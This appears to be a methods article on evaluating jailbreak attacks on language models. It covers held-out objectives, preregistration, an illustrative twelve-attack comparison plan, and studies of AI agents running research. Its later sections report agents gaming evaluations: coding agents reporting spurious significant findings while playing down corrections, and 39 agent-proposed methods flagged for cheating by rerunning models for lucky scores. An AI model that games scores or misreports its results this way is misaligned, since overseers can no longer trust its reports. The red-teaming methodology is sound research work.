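Held-out objectives stay useful for longer if developers can't see them, but secrecy makes results harder to check. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rated 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well they were protected against becoming unreliable over time. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, scored 75. The private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, and the public version scored 9. Twenty of the 26 scored 11 or less.

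These ratings are expert judgments about precautions, not measurements of how long each benchmark lasted. McGregor and colleagues disclose that some of them also worked on AILuminate. They found that scores rose more slowly on the private ARC-AGI than on six other benchmarks, but they say seven benchmarks are too few for a conclusion.

HarmBench's test set is public, so it depends on researchers following its rules. MLCommons instead controls access. It keeps full records for authorized auditors, and one of its member organizations has reviewed the attack code. Outsiders without access have to trust that review. Benchmark maintainers could reduce this problem by publishing each test set when they retire it, so that anyone could check the old results.

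Repeated scoring leaks information about a test set even when the set is secret, as the theory of adaptive reuse predicts. McGregor and colleagues count unlimited runs as a serious risk and credit AILuminate for restricting them. The safest rule is to give each attack one final score on each test set.

Objectives also become less useful once developers have trained their models to refuse them. Every attack may then score near zero, and the benchmark can no longer separate good attacks from bad ones. Replacing the objectives takes a lot of work. To choose its 264 prompts, MLCommons ran about 12,000 candidates on 12 models, which produced about 144,000 responses, and two people then chose from a shortlist of 825. Jailbreak Distillation can produce new prompts with little human effort, but someone still has to write new objectives for it.

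Results from a refreshed benchmark also can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The average Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.6 in version 1.0, but the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. Maple and colleagues rightly warn against reading the smaller gap as an improvement in safety. Running some of the same models and attacks on both versions, with the same judge, would make the results comparable.

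### Attackers who choose their own objectives

A real attacker who wants one particular set of instructions can tune an attack for that request alone, and may not care whether it works on any other. One reproduced success is enough to show that a target can be broken, so that claim requires neither generalization nor a held-out set.

A benchmark score is usually meant to predict what attackers could do, but an attacker's request is probably not in the benchmark. A score inflated by tuning on the benchmark will therefore overstate the attacker's chances of success on that new objective. Attacks that are tuned separately for each request, such as GCG, can also be tuned for each held-out objective.

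The attacker's freedom to choose affects which objectives to hold out. An average over many types of harm is a poor guide to how well a model resists someone who wants help with a chemical weapon, so the held-out objectives for that attacker should be about chemical weapons. Attackers with no fixed aim can look for the weakest domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $24 in the model's weakest domain, less than half of the $58 estimated for the model overall.

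Attackers also benefit when an attack generalizes, because with one that works on only a single request, they would need a new search for each request. The first universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost an estimated $278, or less than $3 per request if used for 100 requests in the same domain.

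## Preregistering a comparison of attacks

Even with new objectives, researchers can still choose the judge, the subset and the significance test after they see the scores. Preregistration limits this freedom. Before the final comparison, they write down their hypotheses and their planned experiments and analysis, and file the plan with a service that records the date. Afterward they report every planned test and disclose anything they did differently.

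In Gelman and Loken's notation, preregistration replaces $T(y;\phi(y))$, where the analysis depends on the results $y$, with $T(y;\phi)$, where it doesn't. The preregistered plan also fixes the family of tests. If it lists eleven comparisons and the paper reports four, readers can see that seven are missing and that a correction for four tests is too lenient.

Researchers can still depart from the plan, for instance when a provider withdraws a model halfway through the study. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) argues that a disclosed departure doesn't invalidate a study, because readers can judge how much it matters. The paper also warns that a preregistered study can still use a poor measure.

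### Registered reports and held-out sets

In a registered report, reviewers assess the research question and methods before anyone runs the experiments. The journal then publishes the accepted paper whether the result is positive or negative (Bell and Kampman, 2021, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*). This reduces publication bias, which ordinary preregistration does not prevent, because a researcher can preregister a study, dislike the result and never publish it. Ordinary preregistration is easier because it needs only a time stamp, while a registered report needs qualified reviewers.

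A comparison of attacks needs both a held-out set and preregistration. A held-out set restricts access to the test data but doesn't fix the analysis in advance, so a researcher could still report results from whichever judge scores a new attack highest. Preregistration alone doesn't stop a researcher from trying many variants on the test objectives and then preregistering a test of the top scorer on those same objectives. The winner's curse would inflate that result even if the researcher followed the plan exactly.

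### Preregistration in machine learning

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried preregistration in two workshops, *The pre-registration experiment* in 2020 and *The pre-registration workshop* in 2021. Researchers submitted papers without results and ran the experiments after acceptance. Hofman and colleagues point out that most fields would call these registered reports. The 2020 proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers, including one on adversarial robustness. dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists only three. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) wrote in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that the 2021 workshop did not yet seem to have changed practice.

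Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter procedure with two forms and no reviewers. Researchers complete the first form before training a model, stating the research question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the rival methods. They complete the second after choosing a final model but before testing it, recording the model's settings, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first form.

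The first form matters because the definition of the task can determine how impressive a result looks. Hofman and colleagues cite an earlier study of how widely social media posts spread. With the same data and model specification, predicting whether a post would get at least 10 reposts gave an accuracy close to 100%, but predicting the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation.

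They then watched six doctoral students use the forms in 90-minute sessions. Each student built a model to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables. Several had to be reminded to commit to specific choices, and one wanted to register two versions of the task. Another decided during training that a different way of filling in missing values would be better, but kept to the plan. When asked what they would do if test accuracy were disappointing, three described steps that involved going back to the test data.

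The study had no comparison group, and the researchers were present to give reminders, so it can't show that the forms reduce false findings. A form alone may not be enough, since half of the students had just used one and still didn't treat the test data as something to use only once.

### An audit of rankings

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) give a larger example in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*. They rescored models' saved outputs under different rules, so any change in the ranking had to come from the scoring. Most of the models extract relationships between people, places and other entities from documents. The team froze its plan, which included three confirmatory comparisons, on October 3, 2026.

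In the exploratory part of the study, Lu and colleagues made 57 checks on 21 pairs of models and found 13 reversals in their order. Ten came from changing the threshold for accepting a prediction, three from using a corrected answer key, and none from changing the scoring formula. The checks shared models, so the reversals are not independent.

The ten threshold reversals all compared a fixed cutoff of 0.5 with each model's own method of choosing a cutoff. For one family of models, the fixed cutoff lowered the score by 47 to 61 points. Lu and colleagues tried to classify the practice in a sample of ten papers and found that only one used a fixed cutoff, while seven used adaptive or learned ones. Many of the reversals may therefore come from a rule that few researchers would apply to those models.

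The main answer-key example is more relevant to ordinary practice. It compares two models on how much better each does on relationships stated within one sentence than on those that span several. The first model's gap was 3.1 points larger than the second's under the original key and 0.5 points smaller under the corrected key. The 3.6-point change was significant, but the 0.5-point difference was not, so the correction removed the original difference without clearly reversing it.

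Lu and colleagues also give a simple condition under which a new scoring rule can't reverse a ranking. If the rule moves the two scores by $m_A$ and $m_B$ points, the order must stay the same whenever

$$|\text{original lead}| > m_A + m_B.$$

If a new judge changes one attack's success rate by 5 percentage points and another's by 4, whichever attack led by more than 9 points will still lead. Red-teamers can check this by rescoring saved responses with the new judge, without rerunning the attacks.

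#### Departures from the plan

The team logged 147 amendments, and some of the data predated the plan. The first confirmatory comparison used existing results from older models, and three training runs for the third took place in September. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the work confirmatory "in discipline rather than prospectively registered".

The third comparison also shows how a vague plan can leave room for choice. One part of the plan named a statistic calculated over 15 random seeds, and another named a different main measure. The team ran the significance test on the second measure, averaged over three training runs. That measure's average was positive, while the first statistic was negative for 13 of the 15 seeds. The team downgraded the result to preliminary. The other two comparisons remained significant without it.

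Some predictions failed, and the paper reports them. One was that two quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.7, but the observed correlation was −0.96. Lu and colleagues judged this test uninformative because it used only six data points from two tasks. That is reasonable, but they made the judgment after seeing the result. Readers can take this into account because the original prediction is on record.

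The team itself attests to the record's time stamps and rebuilt the history of its code repository before release, so the repository's dates are not independent evidence. Hofman and colleagues suggested committing plans to a code repository as a lightweight form of registration, but a registry run by someone else is safer because researchers can't rewrite its dates.

### A plan for twelve attacks

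Suppose researchers want to compare a new attack with eleven others, one of which repeats the unmodified request. The table gives a short plan. Its numbers are illustrative, but a real plan should be equally specific.

| Item | What the researchers commit to |
|---|---|
| Objectives | 400 objectives, with near-duplicates kept together: 100 for development and 300 for the test |
| Targets | Three named model versions for development and four others for the test |
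| Budget | At most 50 responses from the target per objective, including those used in the search, and the same limit on other computing for every attack |
| Seeds | One run per objective and target, with each seed taken from a list in the plan |
| Judge and threshold | One named model version and prompt, which gives a yes-or-no verdict on the single response that each run submits |
| Judge check | A second named judge scores every submitted response, and people label 100 per attack without knowing which attack produced them |
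| Tuning | 20 settings for each attack, tried only on development objectives and targets |
| Primary comparison | The new attack's ASR minus each rival's, averaged over the four test targets and paired by objective |
| Correction | Holm, across the eleven two-sided tests |
| Stopping rule | No scoring until all runs are complete; if money runs out, every attack stops at the same point in a randomly ordered list of objectives |
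| Exclusions | A refusal or blocked request counts as a failure; after three technical errors on one target, the objective is dropped for all attacks on that target |

This requires 14,400 runs and up to 720,000 responses. The matched budget, explicit definition of success and judge check fit the recommendations of Nguyen and colleagues. Submitting only one response per run keeps the judge's errors from accumulating over 50 attempts, but each attack then needs its own way to recognize a success.

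The score needs to be defined just as carefully. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides successes by attempts rather than by objectives, so an objective attacked in six ways counts six times. This measure is legitimate, but it could rank attacks differently than the share of objectives broken would.

Equal tuning is harder to guarantee, because researchers usually know their own attack best. *Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) recommends separate comparison studies of existing methods, run by people about equally familiar with all of them. It cites a comparison of survival-prediction methods in which almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on how the comparison was designed.

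The stopping rule also prevents early looks at the results. Testing after 150 objectives and again after 300, and accepting a win at either point, would raise the false-positive rate from 5% for a single test to about 8%.

Twelve attacks form 66 pairs, but only eleven include the new attack. The researchers can still publish the other 55 comparisons, along with results for each target and type of harm, if they label them exploratory.

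The plan should also include the expected power. With one target and 300 independent objectives, if two attacks agree on 80% of the objectives, a test at Holm's strictest threshold has about an 86% chance of detecting a 10-point lead but only an 18% chance of detecting a 5-point lead. Averaging over four targets should increase the power, while similarity among the objectives reduces it. The plan should commit the researchers to calling a nonsignificant difference inconclusive.

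### Leaving the attack free to adapt

One objection to preregistration is that attacks have to adapt to the defense, so nobody can write the prompts in advance. In the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, attacks that revised their prompts in response to the target did far better on both models than a family of fixed transformations. A plan that required fixed prompts would therefore underestimate what an attacker can do.

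Researchers can register the procedure instead. Bell and Kampman suggest this for model settings that nobody can predict, where the plan can specify the method of selection or tuning. For the new attack above, the rule could be to try 20 settings on the development objectives and keep

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k \le 20}\ \text{ASR}_{\text{dev}}(A_k),$$

where $A_k$ is the attack with setting $k$. The researchers then deposit a digital fingerprint of the finished code and run it once on the test. The code can still write a different prompt for each objective, read the target's refusals and change tactics, as long as it stays within the budget.

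The significance test remains valid because the choice of attack depends on the development results $D$, not on the test results $y$, so the statistic is $T(y;\phi(D))$ in the earlier notation. A poor selection rule wouldn't invalidate the test, provided the researchers freeze the code before testing and the development and test objectives are independent. Registering the rule mainly lets readers check that the new attack received no more tuning than its rivals.

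If a test target has a defense that the development targets lack, the plan can allow a fixed number of extra trials against that target, using only development objectives. Every attack should get the same number. The results would then apply to attackers who can practice on that defense, but no longer to attacks on a previously unseen target.

Human red-teamers can follow a similar rule. The plan would specify who takes part, how many hours they have and what they know about the defense, but leave their tactics open. If experience with one objective helps with the next, each person's whole campaign counts as one trial.

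### Other objections

Many researchers regard attack research as exploratory. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models without correcting for multiple comparisons, citing the study's "exploratory nature". It found significant differences for 14 of 21 pairs. At the 0.05 level, 21 tests would produce at most about one false positive on average, so most of the 14 differences are probably not due to chance, though they could still reflect judge errors. The exploratory label is accurate, but a correction would have taken almost no effort and would have shown which differences were best supported.

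Exploratory work doesn't need preregistration, and neither does a reproducible break of a single target. The problem arises when researchers present exploratory results as a settled ranking, a mistake that Herrmann and colleagues argue is made in most empirical machine-learning research. Søgaard and colleagues worry that if preregistration comes to be seen as a mark of quality, supervisors will steer students away from open-ended work. They propose letting researchers reclassify a preregistered study as exploratory if it develops in an unexpected way. This seems sensible as long as the original plan stays public.

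A more serious weakness is that researchers can write the plan after seeing the results. A clinical trial clearly starts when the first patient receives treatment, but a red-teamer can run a public benchmark privately, find a winning comparison and register it the next day. The time stamp would prove only that the plan existed before publication.

The best protection is to register before the test data are available. A benchmark organizer could release new objectives only to teams that had already deposited their plans and code, or it could run the code itself. Researchers without such an organizer could commit to testing on the next version of a model, due for release after the registration date. Søgaard and colleagues object that requiring new data would allow only one preregistered study per dataset, but they also argue that new test sets would reduce overfitting to old benchmarks.

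The last common objection is that registration slows down a fast field. This is a good argument against making every attack paper a registered report, since providers could replace the target models before the reviews arrived, but it is much weaker against a time-stamped plan. All six students in Hofman and colleagues' study completed both forms and trained a model within 90 minutes, though a plan for twelve attacks would take longer. Researchers who fear that rivals will copy their ideas can keep the plan private until they publish.

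Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration should be required only for confirmatory research where false positives could do serious harm. That standard would usually exempt a paper introducing a new attack, but would cover a ranking that governments might use to decide which models to buy.

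## When AI agents run the search and the analysis

AI agents now make many of the choices that a preregistered plan is meant to settle in advance. An agent can propose an attack, write the code, compare the results with rivals' and draft the report. It can also try far more variants than a person could. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran agents that proposed 1,601 methods for making AI models safer. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

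Larger searches produce more results that look good by chance, but agents are easier to audit than people. The software that runs an agent can log every trial. Researchers can also reset the agent and repeat the whole search on different data, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first result.

### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested what agents report when a treatment has no effect. They simulated 100 randomized trials of an imaginary employment program, each with 2,000 participants. The program had no effect on any of nine outcomes, measured after 6 and 12 months. The agents received the data, a guide to the variables and a request for "one compelling, defensible finding". The last three columns of the table cover only reports whose main finding was significant.

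| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Median number of tests the agent said it ran | Agent applied a correction | Opening gave the corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

Testing each outcome once at both times would give 18 tests, and 18 independent tests have a 60% chance of at least one false positive. Luna's 98% therefore required a wider search, for example through subgroups of participants. In a companion simulation, Luna's finished programs gave significant results on only 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets with no effects, so the individual tests were sound. The false findings came from choosing among tests after seeing the data.

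The prompt invited the agents to compare outcomes and groups, so these rates partly reflect the request. Realistic data made little difference. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna data from three published economics experiments, after randomly reassigning the treatment or inventing one. Luna reported a significant effect on 99 of 102 datasets.

### Replaying the agent

Their correction estimates how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. Let $p$ be the p-value that the agent reported.

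1. Save a program that runs only the agent's chosen analysis.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the original size.
3. Run the saved program on each subsample. Call the subsample favorable if its p-value is at most $p$, and unfavorable otherwise.
4. Start a fresh copy of the agent on each subsample, with the original prompt.
5. Record whether it chooses the same analysis again, meaning the same statistical model and null hypothesis.

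If the agent repeats its choice on a share $a_1$ of the favorable subsamples and $a_0$ of the unfavorable ones, the selection multiplier and the corrected p-value are

$$\lambda = \frac{a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}, \qquad p_{\text{corrected}} = \lambda\, p.$$

The denominator is the agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis when there is no effect, because a valid p-value is then at or below $p$ with probability $p$. The multiplier is therefore how many times more likely the agent is to choose the analysis when its p-value is at or below $p$ than it is overall. An agent that always runs the same analysis has a multiplier of 1. If an agent always reports the smallest of 20 independent p-values, the multiplier is close to 20 when that p-value is very small, so the correction nearly matches Bonferroni's.

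Gunsilius and colleagues applied the method to data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding, Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. In replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favorable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavorable ones. That gives a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. The finding narrowly failed their test because the upper bound on the corrected p-value, which allows for the limited number of replays, was 0.052.

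Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 on the same task, and it usually did not lead with the most striking result. But it reported false findings on 74 of the 100 simulated datasets, so good behavior on one task does not guarantee good behavior on another.

With 640 replays per finding, the correction cut Luna's rate of false findings on the simulated data from 98% to 5.1%. For 19 of Luna's 99 findings, no replay chose the original analysis again, and the method automatically counts such findings as not significant. Gunsilius and colleagues did not test the correction on the other agents' false findings.

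The correction also misses real effects. In one simulation, a test planned in advance would have detected the effect 79% of the time, but the replay method detected it 49.5% of the time. Luna's chosen analyses would have been significant on 68% of new datasets of the same size, so collecting new data is better where possible.

#### What the method assumes

The original test must be valid for an analysis chosen in advance. The data must consist of independent units, so that a subsample resembles a smaller new dataset. No one can revise the prompt after seeing results, because a replay can't reproduce a person's decisions. The agent must also report truthfully which analysis it ran and judge correctly whether two analyses match. For weaker agents, Gunsilius and colleagues recommend having a stronger model check the matches.

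Two other conditions are harder to meet. The agent has to repeat its choice often enough to measure, but in the simulated data, Luna did so on only 0.3% of unfavorable subsamples. Its choice must also depend on the results at least as strongly in small subsamples as in the full data. This can fail if a competing effect is visible in 2,000 records but not in 200. In that case, the replays estimate the wrong multiplier, and running more of them only makes that estimate more precise.

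### Why the agents' own corrections failed

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, but none gave the corrected p-value as the main result. The Claude models did warn readers more often. Sonnet opened 65% of its reports of significant findings, and Opus 54%, with a warning that the finding failed a correction or could be due to chance.

Putting the corrected p-value first would not have solved the problem, because the agents counted only the tests they had run, and that number depended on the data. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests, and Holm's correction raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests.

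This is the problem Gelman and Loken described, because a valid family must include the analyses the agent would have run if the data had looked different. Sol's replays produced 129 distinct analyses, so its list of 26 was too short to be valid. Correcting for those 26 was already enough to make the finding non-significant, and a Bonferroni correction for 129 would raise the p-value to 1. The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053 because it adjusts only for how much Sol's choice depended on the results.

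The agents' corrections were also inconsistent. On 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of its reports and made no correction in the other nine. Its corrections kept 30 of the 49 true findings, while a correction based on Sol's behavior on data with no effects kept 39.

### Agents that reuse their benchmarks

Some agents try to improve a system by keeping each change that raises its score on a fixed test set. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often such changes fail to help. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts types of forest cover. Each run reused one test set of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples for 200 rounds. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether each accepted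 change was a real improvement.

Their own rule, REUSE, tells the agent only whether it accepted a change, never the score. It then applies a paired significance test whose error budget shrinks as the search continues. In round $t$, after $m$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, the budget for each candidate is

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(m+1)(m+2)\,\binom{t-1}{m}\,K^{m+1}},$$

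where $\alpha$ is the probability of accepting any false improvement during the whole run. The binomial term counts the ways in which $m$ of the earlier rounds could have ended in an accepted change, and the power of $K$ counts which candidate could have won each time. The test data can influence the agent's proposals only through this history, so covering every possible history makes the tests valid. The Ladder relies on a similar counting argument.

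The table compares four of the eight rules tested, with 30 runs for each combination of rule and test-set size. Improvements are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Rule for accepting a change | Final improvement, 2,000 examples | False improvements accepted in 30 runs | Final improvement, 10,000 examples | False improvements accepted in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 7.04 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
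| Significant at 0.05 | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

Accepting whatever scored highest produced as good a final system as REUSE did, although about one in five of the changes accepted with the smaller test set were useless or harmful. These false improvements made the record of which changes worked unreliable. A red-teamer who only wants a strong attack might accept an unreliable record, but a paper claiming that a particular idea makes attacks stronger needs a reliable one.

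The experiment is weaker evidence that REUSE's extra protection was necessary. Plain Bonferroni doesn't account for adaptive reuse, yet it accepted no false improvements either. Bonferroni's much smaller gain with 2,000 examples is hard to explain by stricter thresholds, because by the formula REUSE's thresholds become stricter than Bonferroni's early in the run. REUSE may have tested stronger candidates, since it lets an agent choose among them on development data first.

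### One idea, many implementations

Even a real improvement may come from how one program was written rather than from the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents implement the same written ideas many times, for a total of 3,048 attempts on 31 classification tasks. Each description specified how the idea had to work but left other choices open.

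The main comparison used 18 tasks with four ideas each. Agents wrote five programs per idea, and Ning and colleagues picked the idea with the best average score and kept its best program. They then compared that program with twelve new implementations of the same idea, using data they had not used for the selection. They ran this comparison for a simple process with a few model calls and for a more autonomous agent. The figures are in accuracy points above the baseline, with penalties for programs that failed or strayed from the description.

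| Process | Selected program | New implementations of the same idea | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) |
| Autonomous | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

Most of the selected program's advantage over the baseline disappeared when another agent reimplemented the idea. The selected code was better than a typical implementation, partly because some of the new attempts failed. Luck on the selection data can't explain the difference, because the final scores came from separate data.

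The average is a poor guide to a typical task, though. The median difference was about 0.03 points for the simple process and 0.02 for the autonomous one. Among programs that a model judged faithful to the description, the autonomous agent's difference was 0.33 points, but it fell to 0.01 when Ning and colleagues removed a single task. They also ran four primary tests of whether other ways of combining several implementations would lead to better choices of idea. These tests found no clear effect, and the smallest p-value after Holm's correction was 0.56.

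New random seeds would not have revealed this variation, because 69% to 83% of the programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds. Running one program repeatedly gives little information about how another implementation of the idea would perform.

### Benchmarks the agent never sees

Chen and colleagues, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, kept one benchmark hidden from their agents. For each of ten safety problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, applied them to a small open model and tried to raise its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions.

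The hidden benchmark was in a separate user account that only the evaluation program could read. For jailbreaks, the agents worked to improve scores on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the hidden benchmark was StrongREJECT, which uses different attacks and a different grading method.

For all ten problems, the method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. If each method had been equally likely to help or harm, all ten would have beaten it about one time in 1,000. But the untrained model is easy to beat, and beating it doesn't show how much of the gain on the visible benchmarks carried over to the hidden one. In another experiment, improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalized.

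Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, so the hidden benchmark could no longer serve as a final test of that choice. They evaluated the chosen methods with Petri, in which one AI model tries to draw bad behavior out of another over several turns. The methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

The agents had to describe each method before training, and the system froze the description before any results came in. A separate model checked that the code matched the description. Even so, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three of its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with human researchers' ideas favors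 the agents, because the agents' best results are the highest of roughly 150 scored methods per problem.

A check for side effects was too weak to show that the models had kept their abilities, because it rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, but each drop was small enough to pass. Drops in all ten are unlikely to be chance, but this pattern can't be detected by checking each method separately.

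### What carries over to red teaming

None of these four studies had agents search for attacks, so all of this is untested in that setting. The hidden benchmark is the easiest part to adopt. Researchers could hide the final objectives, targets and judge from the agent that designs the attack, and test each finished attack with them once.

The replay study concerns the statistical analysis of datasets, which is closest to the analysis of saved verdicts in red teaming. Researchers could give an agent the verdicts for random subsets of the objectives and see whether it still reports the same judge, category of harm and comparison. This would require no new attack runs, and putting near-duplicate objectives in the same subset would help keep the subsets independent. But a tenth of 300 objectives is only 30, and an agent may behave quite differently with so few.

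Replaying the search for attacks would be much harder. Each reported win would require running the whole search against the target hundreds of times, and the agent might never produce the same attack twice. The provider might also update or retire the target before the replays were finished.

REUSE would need private objectives and an agent that learns only whether it has improved. With 300 objectives, and two versions of an attack that get the same verdict on 80% of them, the smallest detectable gain in the first round would be about 8 percentage points, according to the approximation by Sun and colleagues. By round 50, after three accepted changes, it would be about 18 points, even if the agent tested only one candidate per round. REUSE could then confirm a large gain, but not the small gains that make up most searches.

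Researchers could also have several agents implement each attack from the same description and report the spread in results. Fang and colleagues' re-implementations of a single attack differed enough to suggest that this spread may be much wider than the roughly one point Ning and colleagues found.

### What a search log should contain

A complete log should let an outsider count the comparisons, check the reported scores and repeat the search. For an attack-designing agent, it should contain:

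- the agent's exact model version, prompt, tools, settings and starting files, including any notes from earlier sessions
- the code for every attack variant and the variant it came from, including those that crashed or that the agent abandoned
- every scoring run, including repeats, with the targets, objectives, judge, seed, budget and individual verdicts
- what the agent saw after each run, such as every verdict, an average score or only a yes or no
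- every analysis of the results, including the judges, thresholds, subsets and tests that the paper leaves out
- every human intervention, such as a new prompt or a decision to stop a session
- the times of all these events, and of any access to the held-out set

Exact times matter because automated studies move quickly. Ning and colleagues fixed their selection rules only 73 seconds before the final evaluation began, and without time stamps nobody could verify that the rules came first.

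The software that runs the agent should write the log, since the agent's own account may be incomplete. The log also has to cover every session. A researcher who runs ten searches and publishes the log of one leaves out the comparisons made in the other nine, even if that one log is complete.

Even a complete log can't show what the agent would have done with different data, so replay is still useful. The log may also omit some of the agent's reasoning, because the GPT models return only summaries of their reasoning. Publishing working attacks could be dangerous, but researchers can release the counts, scores and digital fingerprints of the files, and let trusted auditors read the rest.
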